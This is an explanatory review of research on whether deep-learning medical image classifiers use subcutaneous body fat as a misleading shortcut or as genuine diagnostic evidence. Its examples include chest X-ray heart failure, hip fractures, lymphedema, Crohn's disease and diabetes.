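# Subcutaneous fat as a shortcut in medical image classifiers

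## How body fat comes to predict a diagnosis

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan and returns the probability that the patient has a particular disease. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn their rules from thousands of example scans instead of following rules written by a doctor, and the learned rules may not resemble a radiologist's. If the patients with a disease had more fat under the skin than the other patients in the examples, a network can score well even if its output only tracks fat. Whether that is a fault depends on why the fat and the disease occurred together.

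### How developers train and test a classifier

Developers start with scans that already have a label, such as "heart failure" or "no heart failure". The label may come from a biopsy, a laboratory test or a radiologist's report. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how developers usually divide these scans. They use a training set to fit the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and a validation set to monitor progress during training. They set aside a hold-out test set until training is over.

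During training, the network repeatedly computes a probability for each scan, a loss function expresses the gap between that probability and the label as a single number, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that number. The loss function doesn't refer to hearts or lungs, so the network can learn to use any feature of the image that lowers the number.

Developers then evaluate the network on the test set. Accuracy is the share of all patients it classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. All three depend on the probability threshold developers choose for classifying a patient as diseased. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on that threshold, is the probability that the network gives a random diseased patient a higher score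 than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

These scores measure performance on patients like those in the original collection. Castro and colleagues point out that scans in later clinical use arrive without verified labels, so it is hard or impossible for a hospital to notice a drop in performance.

### How fat appears on a scan

Subcutaneous fat is the layer between the skin and the muscle. Visceral fat lies deeper, around the organs in the abdomen. Researchers often have no measurement of either, so they use body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obese. BMI is a rough substitute for measuring fat because weight includes muscle and bone and does not show where the fat is.

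An X-ray image records how much of the beam gets through the body. The overview *Advancements in Medical Radiology Through Multimodal Machine Learning* lists five levels of brightness, from air (darkest) through fat, soft tissue and bone to metal (brightest), so fat looks somewhat darker than muscle. An ordinary X-ray flattens the body into one picture, in which the fat in front of and behind the lungs overlaps them. Extra fat is still easy to see at the sides of the chest, where it forms a thicker band of soft grey. In large patients, according to the Brazilian position statement *Care of patients with obesity in the Emergency Department*, overlapping tissue can make a chest X-ray hard to interpret, and one exposure may not cover the whole region.

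Computed tomography (CT) avoids the overlap by reconstructing cross-sections. Fat shows up as a dark ring under the skin and as dark areas between the organs. CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units, with water at zero. The cancer study *Integrated CT-based assessment of muscle and adiposity for risk stratification* counted −190 to −30 as subcutaneous fat, −150 to −50 as visceral fat and −29 to +150 as muscle. The visceral range falls entirely inside the subcutaneous one, so brightness alone cannot separate the two. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) make the same observation in *Automated Muscle and Fat Segmentation in Computed Tomography*. Separating them requires segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to each tissue, by hand or with a model.

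The appearance of fat on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) depends on the settings. *Clinical Application of Skeletal Muscle Quantity and Quality Assessment* explains that fat is white and muscle is dark in the common T1-weighted image. *Investigation of the Relationship between the Mid_Thigh Adipose Tissue Distribution* describes the Dixon technique, which uses the different magnetic properties of fat and water to produce one image of each. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Determined Visceral Fat Reduction Associates with Enhanced IL-10* separated subcutaneous from visceral fat by drawing a line along the inner border of the trunk muscles.

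Ultrasound shows subcutaneous fat as a layer near the top of the image, between the bright lines of the skin and the muscle sheath. Its thickness varies widely. *Multi-resolution tone mapping for high dynamic range medical ultrasound images* reports that the abdominal wall in pregnant women is 1.2 to 3.46 cm thick at normal BMI and 1.67 to 6.82 cm thick in obesity.

Fat also changes parts of the image that contain no fat. In ultrasound, it pushes the organs farther from the probe and weakens the signal at depth. In *Deconstruction and reconstruction of degrading effects in ultrasound imaging*, Soulioti, Jones-Sinnott and colleagues (2026) attribute further degradation to layers of fat and connective tissue, which distort the beam and reflect it back and forth, adding false echoes over the real ones. *The application of high-performance ultrasound probes increases anatomic depiction in obese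 patients* reports a trial of 40 lean and obese people in which images of the liver and kidneys got worse as BMI rose. On CT, a large body adds noise and streaks. Many scanners also change their X-ray output automatically to suit the patient's size, according to the systematic review *Image Quality Standardization in Radiomics*.

Radiologists sometimes crop a large patient's CT image to the internal organs, according to *Methodological standards for body composition assessment* (Prado, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026). This removes the fat but leaves the image noise, so a network could in principle still estimate the patient's size from the graininess of the liver.

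### Shortcuts, skew and confounders

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of the problem. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures that always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures of the same kind easily. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by position.

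The network passed its test because a test set split off at random from the training collection has the same stars in the same corners, so a rule about position and a rule about shape score the same. The two rules can score differently only on data that differ systematically from the training data. A larger collection does not help if all of it has the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the image, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Newer models have the same problem. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) digitally added one disease to chest X-rays and found that publicly available models changed their predictions for other diseases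 too. The false cue in that study was another disease, not fat, but the paper lists body size among the attributes that models can estimate accurately from an image.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) deliberately built a link with obesity into a set of chest X-rays. Their paper, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, gives the clearest definitions of skew and shortcuts as they apply to body fat. They define skew as a difference in disease rate between patients with and without some attribute. If heart failure is more common among the obese patients in the training data, the data are skewed, and a network can lower its loss by responding to body fat instead of an enlarged heart. Body fat is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease and may fail elsewhere.

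A confounder is a variable related to both the image and the diagnosis, so the two correlate even when the disease is not visible in the image. The hospital was the confounder in the pneumonia case.

A network encodes fat if someone can recover the amount of fat from its internal features, and it uses fat if changing the fat in an image changes its diagnosis. Encoding is far easier to demonstrate, but a network that encodes fat may not use it.

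### Four routes from fat to a label

Fat may help to cause the disease. Excess fat can lead to heart failure, which enlarges the heart on the image, and it also thickens the outline of the body. *Effect of Body Mass Index in Coronary CT Angiography* names obesity as a significant risk factor for coronary heart disease, stroke and heart failure. Even a hospital that collected its X-rays without bias would therefore expect more heart failure among its larger patients. A thick outline indicates higher risk, but it does not show whether a particular patient's heart has begun to fail, which is what the doctor ordered the X-ray to find out. The thick layer under the skin may also be a proxy for visceral fat, which lies deeper and which Chen and colleagues connect strongly with metabolic disturbance and cardiovascular risk. They treat the balance between visceral and subcutaneous fat as a separate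 measure of metabolic risk.

Disease can also change how subcutaneous fat looks on an image. Prado and colleagues note that fluid retention is common in kidney disease, liver disease, cancer and critical illness, and that the fluid often spreads through the fat and makes its boundaries unclear. Illness can also cause rapid weight loss, in which case the diagnosis is associated with a thin layer of fat rather than a thick one. These changes are effects of the disease, much as a white patch in the lung is an effect of pneumonia, so it would be a mistake to call them shortcuts.

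Sometimes body fat predicts a diagnosis because the two have a common cause. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, describe the general case: a confounder affects two attributes of the patient, the image reflects both, and a network can predict one attribute from the other. Age is a possible confounder. *Clinical Application of Skeletal Muscle Quantity and Quality Assessment* shows more subcutaneous fat in the thighs of older men than of younger men, and older people are also more prone to sarcopenia, the progressive loss of muscle mass and strength. A classifier for sarcopenia could therefore do fairly well on thigh scans of men of all ages by responding to the fat. This example is only an illustration, since Müller and Berens did not test fat.

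The last route is through patient selection. Body size and suspected disease can both affect whether and how a patient gets scanned, so a dataset that contains only scanned patients can show a correlation between fat and disease even if the two are unrelated in the population. Castro and colleagues call this selection bias and warn that it is hard to correct without knowing how the selection worked.

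Ordinary clinical practice can select patients by size. *Severe Obesity-Induced Computed Tomography Restrictions* describes a 224.8 kg patient with a kidney infection in a hospital whose CT scanner had a 204 kg limit. The scan that confirmed the diagnosis came only after discharge, so such a patient would be missing from that hospital's CT records of the admission. Size can also make patients more likely to be included in a collection. Soulioti and colleagues note that ultrasound sometimes fails in people with thick abdominal fat. Some of them need MRI instead, which increases the share of larger bodies in an MRI collection. If a developer took images of diseased livers from a weight-loss surgery clinic and images of healthy livers from slim volunteers, fat would predict the label almost perfectly.

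Body size can also distort the labels. The review *The Impact of Overweight and Obesity on Pregnancy* cites a study in which routine ultrasound detected 27.3% of serious fetal anomalies in obese women and 46.3% in women of normal weight. If a developer used those readings as labels, the obese women's scans would be labeled "normal" more often, even if anomalies were equally common in both groups. A network trained on them could learn to associate a thick abdominal wall with a healthy fetus.

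### Which links survive a move to another hospital

Links between fat and disease that rest on biology are the most likely to hold at other hospitals. If fat helps to cause heart failure in one city, it presumably does so in another, although the strength of the correlation will vary with how many patients are obese and what else is making them ill. Jabbour and colleagues say the same of age and pneumonia, noting that learning a skew may improve performance if it holds across populations. Links that arise because a disease changes the fat should also hold, provided that the new hospital sees the disease at a similar stage. A clinic that catches kidney disease early, for example, will see less swelling.

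A link that comes from a shared cause is less dependable. The correlation between thigh fat and sarcopenia depends on a mixture of ages, so most of it would disappear in a geriatric ward, where everyone is old. Links that come from selection or scanning are the most fragile, because they depend on one table's weight limit or one clinic's referral habits. Even when the patients are alike, a change of equipment can weaken a link. In the trial of ultrasound probes, the better probes reduced the loss of image quality in obese patients, so a network that inferred size from poor image quality would lose part of its cue when the hospital bought better probes.

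A shortcut can keep working in a new hospital even if it isn't evidence of disease. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, an essay by one of the researchers on a pneumonia study that pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, discusses portable X-ray machines, which staff wheel to patients too sick to leave their beds. Hospitals use these machines in much the same way everywhere, so the link between portable X-rays and sicker patients would probably hold in a new hospital, but it reveals nothing about the lungs. Similarly, when fat is a risk factor for a disease, it can help predict the diagnosis in a new hospital without showing whether the patient has the disease.

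When the link does break, the resulting errors affect some groups more than others. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes how a network that has learned an unfair difference in disease rates between groups loses its calibration when it is used on patients among whom that difference is absent. Its predicted probabilities no longer match observed frequencies, and it over-diagnoses or under-diagnoses one or more of the groups.

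A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 500 obese and 500 lean. The disease affects 400 of the obese patients and 100 of the lean ones. A rule that ignores every organ and labels all obese patients diseased and all lean patients healthy would be right about 400 patients in each group, which makes it 80% accurate. A test set drawn at random from the same hospital would give about the same accuracy, so the result would give no reason to suspect the rule.

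In a second invented hospital, with the same numbers of obese and lean patients, half of each group has the disease. The rule is right about 250 obese patients and 250 lean ones, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Comparing the hospitals' overall disease rates would not have revealed the problem, because both are 50%. When the groups are the same size, the rule's accuracy is the average of the share of obese patients with the disease and the share of lean patients without it, and it can fall below chance. If only 100 of the 500 obese patients had the disease and 400 of the 500 lean ones did, the rule would be right 20% of the time. Müller and Berens illustrate shortcut learning with a correlation that reverses like this between training and testing.

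## The case that fat is a false cue

The case that fat is a false cue rests on two claims, that neural networks can easily detect body fat in a scan and that they will use it when it correlates with the label in the training data. If both claims are right, a developer whose heart-failure patients are heavier than the others should expect a classifier that partly diagnoses obesity. There is good evidence that networks can detect fat, at least in X-rays, but the evidence that they use it as a false cue comes mostly from one 2020 experiment in which the researchers deliberately created the link between obesity and disease.

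### Networks can read body fat from an X-ray

Jabbour and colleagues studied 1,296 patients who developed acute hypoxemic respiratory failure, a sudden shortage of oxygen in the blood, at a large hospital in 2017 and 2018. They trained a DenseNet-121, a widely used image network, to recognise patients with a BMI of 30 or more from the frontal chest X-rays taken closest to onset. With fewer than 1,000 patients for training, the network reached an AUROC of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.94) on patients it had not seen. In patients from the same hospital, the AUROC was 0.96 for sex and 0.72 for being 63 or older, so obesity was one of the easier attributes to recognise.

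The researchers thought the network was probably responding to visible body fat. That is plausible, but they had no direct measurement of fat to check this against.

Alipour, Gratzl and colleagues (2025), in *XComposition*, collected records from 30 American health systems of 1,118 adults who had a chest X-ray and an abdominal CT within three months of each other. They used segmentation software to measure the subcutaneous fat on the CT, from the lowest vertebra of the chest to the bottom of the lower back, and trained a network to estimate that volume from the X-ray. In 215 patients held back for testing, the correlation between the estimate and the CT measurement was 0.78 for subcutaneous fat and 0.70 for visceral fat. Most of the measured fat lies below the bottom edge of an ordinary chest X-ray, so the network must have inferred it from the part of the chest that was visible.

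A small model given only the patient's age, sex, height and weight estimated subcutaneous fat about as well as the network did from the X-ray alone, with a correlation of 0.77. Combining the X-ray with those four clinical facts raised the correlation to 0.85. Alipour and colleagues also estimated the area of subcutaneous fat at the third lumbar vertebra, in the lower back, and reported a correlation of 0.81, apparently with the clinical facts included. One of their worst estimates came from an X-ray that cut off part of the trunk. The network estimated 1,525 cubic centimetres of subcutaneous fat, but the CT showed 6,320. This error fits the idea that the network gets much of its information from the sides of the chest.

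*A deep-learning method using computed tomography scout images* reports a similar result for body weight. Networks estimated weight from chest and abdominal scout images, the flat previews that a CT scanner takes before the main scan, with an average error of less than 5 kg. Weight is not the same as fat, and the developers of both systems trained them specifically to estimate body size or composition. These results show that the images contain the information, but not that a network trained to diagnose a disease would use it.

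Fat is also much harder to detect in some scans than in others. In *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), researchers in Copenhagen trained a network to predict which of several bands the mother's BMI fell into from pregnancy ultrasound images. The AUROC was about 0.65 for images of the fetus and 0.52, barely better than chance, for images of the cervix. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 0.91 for recognising a BMI of 30 or more, which is a different task. The cervical images came from a probe inside the vagina, whose beam does not cross the abdominal wall, which may be why BMI was so hard to predict from them. The researchers also examined an existing network that predicts premature birth from cervical images, and could recover BMI from its internal features with an AUROC of only 0.53. Since that network hardly encodes BMI, it is unlikely to be relying on it.

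### An experiment that made obesity match heart failure

To test whether a diagnostic network would use obesity, Jabbour and colleagues trained networks to recognise heart failure in 488 patients, selected so that every patient with heart failure was obese and every patient without it was not. About 59 of these patients (12%) had heart failure. They trained a comparison network on 477 patients among whom obesity and heart failure were unrelated, and about 48 of those (10%) had heart failure. They then tested the networks on the same 111 patients, among whom the two conditions were again unrelated.

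The network trained on the skewed group was worse at recognising heart failure, although its training data included slightly more cases. The paper plots the two AUROCs for obesity without giving their values, but it reports a significance test. The researchers resampled the test patients 1,000 times, and the network trained on the unskewed group scored lower in only 3% of the samples.

In a separate comparison, the researchers trained a network in the ordinary way on the skewed patients, and it became, for practical purposes, an obesity detector. Its heart-failure scores predicted heart-failure diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.55 (interval 0.41 to 0.69), so it may have done no better than guessing. The same scores predicted obesity with an AUROC of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.89). The two conditions were unrelated in the test patients, so a network that responded only to failing hearts would have scored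 about 0.5 on obesity.

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is the best evidence that a diagnostic network will exploit body fat, but it used the most extreme skew possible. Obesity gave the right diagnosis for every patient in the training set, so nothing in the loss function pushed the network to use the heart's appearance. Training data from an ordinary hospital would include lean patients with heart failure and obese patients without it, and each of them would raise the loss of a network that relied on fat alone. The researchers say they chose the extreme case for illustration.

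The experiment also can't show which sign of obesity the network used, because the researchers changed which patients were selected but left the fat in each image as it was. Subcutaneous fat at the sides of the chest is the obvious candidate, but fat overlying the lungs and the poorer image quality in large patients would have predicted the label just as well.

Another possible objection is that selecting patients to create a skew changes who is in the training set, which might explain why the two networks differed. The researchers addressed this by adding an artificial cue. They blurred every X-ray very slightly, using one of two strengths, so that they could match the blur to heart failure without swapping any patients. A network trained to tell the two strengths apart had an AUROC of 0.85 in the version they called moderate, compared with 0.91 for recognising obesity. When the moderate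 blur matched the diagnosis in training, the AUROC for heart failure was 0.51, compared with 0.82 when it did not. Although blur differs from fat, this result makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the choice of patients.

Even so, a cue that a network can easily recognise doesn't always do measurable harm. The same team trained a network to recognise pacemakers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97. Yet the network they trained on patients whose pacemaker status matched their heart failure status did no worse than its comparison network. Few patients had pacemakers and the uncertainty was large, so the test may just have been too weak to detect the harm.

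### Learning pneumonia first

Jabbour and colleagues also tried to stop the network from using obesity. Their idea came from how doctors work. A doctor who has learned to see fluid in the lungs when diagnosing pneumonia can use the same skill to diagnose heart failure. Similarly, a network that first learns to diagnose a disease that isn't linked to obesity in the data should learn features of the lungs and heart, which it can then use to diagnose heart failure.

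The researchers first trained the network on two large public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 14 labels such as pneumonia and fracture. Next they trained it to recognise pneumonia in patients from their own hospital, selected so that pneumonia and obesity were unrelated. They then froze the network, fixing all its parameters except those in the last layer. That layer multiplies each of 1,024 numbers describing the image by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The researchers trained only these weights on the skewed set of heart-failure patients.

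The researchers compared this method with simpler versions of it. The results for the patients with the obesity skew are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Training before the skewed data | Layers trained on the skewed data | AUROC for heart failure | AUROC for obesity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chest X-rays | All | 0.55 (0.41–0.69) | 0.81 (0.73–0.89) |
| Public X-rays | All | 0.61 (0.49–0.73) | 0.81 (0.72–0.88) |
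| Public X-rays | Last only | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.65–0.83) |
| Public X-rays, then pneumonia | Last only | 0.78 (0.66–0.87) | 0.75 (0.66–0.83) |

The full method raised the AUROC for heart failure from 0.55 to 0.78, a large improvement even with only 111 test patients. Most of the gain seems to have come from freezing the network. A network trained first on public X-rays and then retrained in every layer reached only 0.61, and its scores followed obesity as closely as before. Freezing every layer except the last raised the AUROC to 0.74, even without the extra round of pneumonia training on the hospital's own patients. That round added another 0.04, a difference well within the uncertainty. A network trained on pneumonia and heart failure at the same time reached 0.70.

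The right-hand column is less encouraging. After the full treatment, the network's heart-failure score was still higher for an obese patient than for a non-obese one 75% of the time, when the ideal was about 50%. This is probably because the frozen layers still encoded body size. The last layer was learning from patients in whom obesity gave the right answer every time, so training favored putting weight on any traces of obesity among the 1,024 numbers. The researchers claim only that their method reduces the use of shortcuts "at least in part", which is consistent with the obesity results.

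The method also requires the model to first learn a disease that shares visible signs with the target and has little connection with the shortcut. In tests that used only the artificial blur, the method still helped when the blur also correlated weakly with pneumonia. Most of the advantage disappeared when the correlation was strong and the blur was easy or moderately easy to recognise. A hospital whose pneumonia patients are also heavier than average might therefore gain less than the table suggests.

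### Weaker correlations

Nobody seems to have repeated the obesity experiment with a series of weaker skews to find out how strong the link must be before a network uses it. Work on other attributes suggests that the link need not be perfect. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in 4,126 chest X-rays. They chose the images so that 90% of the patients with an effusion came from one sex and one age group, and 90% of those without one came from the other sex and the other age group.

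On new patients with the same skew, the ordinary network was 82.6% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 64.0% on a balanced set and to 42.6%, below chance, when Fay and colleagues reversed the skew. A network that used only sex would have scored about 90%, 50% and 10%, so this one had evidently combined the shortcut with something it learned about effusions. In another experiment, the team skewed sex but not age and used more than twice as many training images. Accuracy was 85.4% with the same skew, 71.5% on balanced patients and 57.4% with the skew reversed.

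None of this evidence concerns fat, and a 90% skew is still far stronger than one would expect between obesity and most diseases. But the evidence rules out the easiest objection to Jabbour and colleagues, that networks learn shortcuts only when the training data contain no exceptions.

### Hip fractures in ordinary hospital data

All the experiments so far relied on skews that researchers had created. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) added no skew to the training data. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture, to build a classifier that recognised fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. They then asked how much of that performance came from the bone.

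The researchers changed the test patients by pairing each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, from a patient who was as similar as possible in certain recorded characteristics. If the classifier had been inferring fractures from those characteristics rather than detecting the fractures themselves, its performance should fall on these pairs.

With randomly chosen comparison patients, the AUROC was 0.77, and matching them for age and sex lowered it only to 0.76. Matching for all five patient variables (age, sex, BMI, pain and a recent fall) lowered it to 0.67. Adding hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority, lowered it to 0.52, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.58. The classifier had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures themselves.

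The study doesn't show that body fat caused the drop from 0.76 to 0.67, because the researchers matched patients on BMI, pain and falls together and never tested BMI separately. They also had to estimate BMI statistically for patients whose records lacked it. Matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two busiest scanners, so some of the drop may be due to the equipment. Hip fractures are more common in people of low body weight, so if fat did contribute, the false cue would have been a thin layer of fat, the opposite of the heart-failure example.

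Badgeley and colleagues also used a frozen network, one trained on everyday photographs, but freezing it did not protect against shortcuts. They reduced the network's description of each X-ray to ten numbers and trained only a simple statistical model on those. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the statistical model received largely information about equipment. Freezing presumably helps only when the frozen part has already learned to represent the disease.

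This kind of failure is not inevitable. Badgeley and colleagues applied the same matching to the predictions of a hip-fracture network that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after. This test was easier to pass because there were fewer recorded variables to match on. The Australian developers had also used about twice as many training images, with fractures in 12% of them, and had cropped each image to the hip joint at high resolution. Badgeley and colleagues had only 572 fracture images for training, and they suspect that this shortage made their model rely more on the easier cues. The heart-failure networks were trained on even fewer positive cases, from about 59 patients.

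### Direct reports of fat as a false cue

The case most needs an example of a classifier that was trained in the normal way, on normal data, and turned out to diagnose a disease from subcutaneous fat unrelated to that disease. There appears to be no firm published report of this for any type of scan.

The closest example is *Computer-aided diagnosis for screening of lower extremity lymphedema*, which describes a classifier for pelvic CT. Lymphedema is swelling caused by a buildup of lymph fluid in the tissues, here in the legs. The developers gave the network fat-enhanced images and used Grad-CAM to map the regions that contributed most to each decision. In the correct positive examples, the maps highlighted the subcutaneous fat at the front and outer side of the affected leg.

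The heat maps also highlighted subcutaneous fat in the images the network misclassified. In a healthy patient wrongly classified as positive, they highlighted the fat on both sides. In a patient with a swollen right leg wrongly classified as negative, they highlighted the fat on the healthy left side. The network may have confused ordinary fat with swelling in the healthy patient, but a heat map can't establish that. In any case, the fluid of lymphedema collects in the subcutaneous tissue, so a good classifier should use that region. The fat in this study is part of the disease, and sometimes misinterpreting it is an ordinary diagnostic error.

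The lack of a direct case is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because researchers need BMI or fat measurements for their test patients to find one. Jabbour and colleagues could test obesity only in their own hospital's patients, since the public chest X-ray collections they used did not supply BMI. Still, anyone who claims that real classifiers commonly rely on subcutaneous fat is extrapolating from an engineered experiment.

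### Counting the same evidence twice

Even if fat raises the probability of a disease in every hospital, a critic can still object to a classifier's undisclosed use of it, because the doctor already knows that the patient is obese. Badgeley and colleagues make this argument about patient and hospital variables in general.

Suppose a disease affects one in five of a doctor's patients, so the odds are 1 to 4, and obesity doubles those odds. For an obese patient, the doctor revises the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. A classifier's output for the patient's X-ray also indicates a doubling of the odds. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, the odds become 4 to 4, or 50%. But if the classifier was responding only to the patient's fat, the X-ray has added no information and the probability is still 33%.

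Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with their hip-fracture data. They combined the image classifier's output with the five patient variables by assuming the two were independent, as a doctor might who didn't know how the classifier worked. This gave an AUROC of 0.84. A single model trained on the image and the patient variables together, which could therefore account for the overlap, reached 0.86. The difference is small but statistically significant. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it would not reveal probabilities that were too high for all of them.

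The objection holds only if a doctor considers the patient's build alongside the classifier's answer. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system working entirely on its own can benefit from patient variables, whether or not anyone knows it is using them.

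## The case that fat is real evidence

Fat can be real evidence for a diagnosis when it is the diseased tissue, when it contributes to the disease, or when doctors already measure it to tell one disease from another. A classifier that ignored fat in these cases would perform worse. The engineered experiment with obesity and heart failure showed that a network can misuse fat, but it did not show that every use of fat is a misuse. The best examples of fat as real evidence are lymphedema, Crohn's disease and type 2 diabetes. Of these, only lymphedema occurs in the layer under the skin itself.

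### A disease of the subcutaneous tissue

Lymphedema fills the tissue under the skin with fluid, and over time the tissue becomes inflamed and scarred and builds up abnormal fat. The pelvic CT study, *Computer-aided diagnosis for screening of lower extremity lymphedema*, tested how well a network could recognise the disease from little except fat. The researchers used 431 scans of 154 women treated for gynecological cancer at one Japanese hospital, and chose one cross-section from each scan, level with the top of the thigh bone. They then made a second version of each picture that kept only the pixels between −125 and −25 Hounsfield units, roughly the range of fat.

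The test set contained 70 scans, half of which showed lymphedema. ResNet-34 classified 60 of them correctly from the ordinary pictures and 65 from the fat-only pictures, where its AUROC was 0.967. ResNet-50, a larger network, did worse on the fat-only pictures, with 59 correct instead of 62, so the improvement may not be reliable. Still, ResNet-34 must have been using fat, because it classified 93% of the scans correctly from pictures that showed almost nothing else.

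ResNet-34 gave one false positive and missed four cases on the fat-only pictures. Its developers think the fat highlighted in the false positive had changed for some other reason, and that one of the missed patients had none of the usual changes.

Ordinary weight gain could cause the same kind of error. The team's earlier screening method compared fat thickness on a patient's thigh before and after cancer surgery, and the researchers acknowledge that the effects of weight changes were difficult to exclude. The network needs only one scan, but it could still misclassify a thick layer as a swollen one. Separate results for lighter and heavier women would help settle this, but the study doesn't give them.

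### Fat as a diagnostic test

Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, closely resembles intestinal tuberculosis on scans, through an endoscope and under the microscope. Confusing them is dangerous because the immune-suppressing drugs used for Crohn's can make tuberculosis worse. *The Overlap Between Crohn's Disease and Intestinal Tuberculosis* (Cazacu, Streba and colleagues, 2026) cites a South Korean study in which doctors had mistaken 11% of the tuberculosis cases for Crohn's and 18% of the Crohn's cases for tuberculosis.

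Some radiologists use fat to tell the two apart. They measure the area of each kind of fat on a CT slice through the lower back, usually at the fourth lumbar vertebra, and calculate:

fat ratio = visceral fat area ÷ subcutaneous fat area

A high ratio favours Crohn's disease. The review *Differentiating gastrointestinal tuberculosis and Crohn's disease* gives a biological reason: researchers believe that mesenteric fat, which lies in the membrane that holds the intestines in place, drives inflammation in the disease. The review traces the test to a South Korean study that also looked at visceral fat as a share of total fat. For that share, a cut-off of 0.46 had a sensitivity of 42.1% and a specificity of 93.3% for Crohn's disease. A share above the cut-off was good evidence for Crohn's disease, because patients with it were about six times as likely to have one as those with tuberculosis.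 More than half of the patients with Crohn's disease did not, however, so a low share was only weak evidence against it.

Doctors in New Delhi then developed a version of the test on the records of 75 patients and checked it on 82 new ones, according to Medical Xpress' *Visceral fat differentiates crohn's from intestinal tuberculosis* (2017). Gupta, Naz and colleagues automated the measurement in *Bridging the Diagnostic Divide* (2024), classifying a ratio of 0.63 or more as Crohn's disease. Manual measurement was 78% accurate, although the team measured only 20 of its 100 scans by hand. Their own program was 74% accurate with a single slice and 77% with a stack of slices, compared with 68% and 73% for TotalSegmentator, a popular segmentation program.

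The researchers warn that the rule works only when the ratio is well away from 0.63. Their program's ratios differed from the manual ones by 12% on average, so it could easily measure a true ratio of 0.63 as 0.55 or 0.71.

In *EXACT-CT* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team tried the test at a second hospital. They chose the cut-off that worked best at the first hospital and applied it unchanged at the second. The AUROC there was 0.80. With Crohn's disease as the positive result, sensitivity was 85% but specificity was only 48%, so the rule would have misdiagnosed about half of the tuberculosis patients as having Crohn's. The best cut-off had also fallen from the earlier 0.63 to 0.29. The team had switched from areas to volumes and changed the brightness range that counted as fat, so the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. The ratio ranked patients fairly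 well at a new hospital, but a doctor could not safely reuse a cut-off that was set with different software.

Subcutaneous fat by itself did much worse in the same study. Its AUROC was 0.68, and the cut-off from the first hospital classified only 45% of the second hospital's patients correctly. Most of the evidence is in the ratio between the two kinds of fat, so a network that responded only to the thickness of the subcutaneous fat would be using a poor substitute. The software in this study was also programmed to calculate the ratio. The results therefore show that fat is evidence about these diseases, but not that a network trained on whole scans would learn to use it properly.

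Some of the difference in fat between Crohn's and tuberculosis patients may simply reflect who had lost more weight. Cazacu and colleagues describe a study in which the tuberculosis patients tended to have a lower BMI. The ratio partly corrects for this, because a thin patient has less of both kinds of fat. Whether plentiful visceral fat suggests Crohn's disease also depends on the comparison group. *Differentiation Between Ulcerative Colitis and Crohn's Disease Using Abdominal Computed Tomography* found less visceral and less subcutaneous fat in patients with newly diagnosed Crohn's disease than in patients with ulcerative colitis, another inflammation of the gut. A network that learned to associate visceral fat with Crohn's disease by comparing it with tuberculosis might therefore do badly in a clinic where the alternative is colitis.

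### Diabetes and the location of fat

Type 2 diabetes is a harder case, because obesity helps to cause it and anyone can measure obesity without a scan. A scan adds the location of the fat. Dietz, Machann and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detection of diabetes from whole-body MRI using deep learning* that fat deep in the abdomen makes people more prone to insulin resistance, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Fat under the skin of the abdomen and thighs seems to protect against it by storing surplus fat where it does little harm. A network that treated all fat as a sign of diabetes would therefore rate some people as more likely to have the disease because of fat that seems to protect them.

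Dietz and colleagues used 2,371 whole-body MRI scans from a hospital in Tübingen, Germany. Most participants had no known diabetes but were at increased risk of it. Each had a glucose tolerance test on the day of the scan, and these tests are a better source of labels than billing records. The network's AUROC was 0.87 for diabetes and 0.68 for prediabetes. It did better than conventional statistical models that used only the measured volumes of total, visceral and arm fat.

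Three clinicians then examined heat maps for 100 images per trait and recorded which parts of the body the maps highlighted. The deep lower abdomen appeared in 89% of the diabetes maps, which fits the biology. The upper legs appeared in 66% and the arms in 51%, which the researchers had not expected because the fat there is mostly subcutaneous and metabolically inactive. The upper legs also appeared in 64% of the BMI maps. If the heat maps are reliable, the network relied mainly on deep fat but may also have detected general obesity.

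The AUROC of 0.87 is probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the version of the network that best recognised diabetes in the validation scans, then included those scans in the final score because they had so few diabetes cases. Some participants also had several scans, and performance on diabetes fell when they used only each person's first scan.

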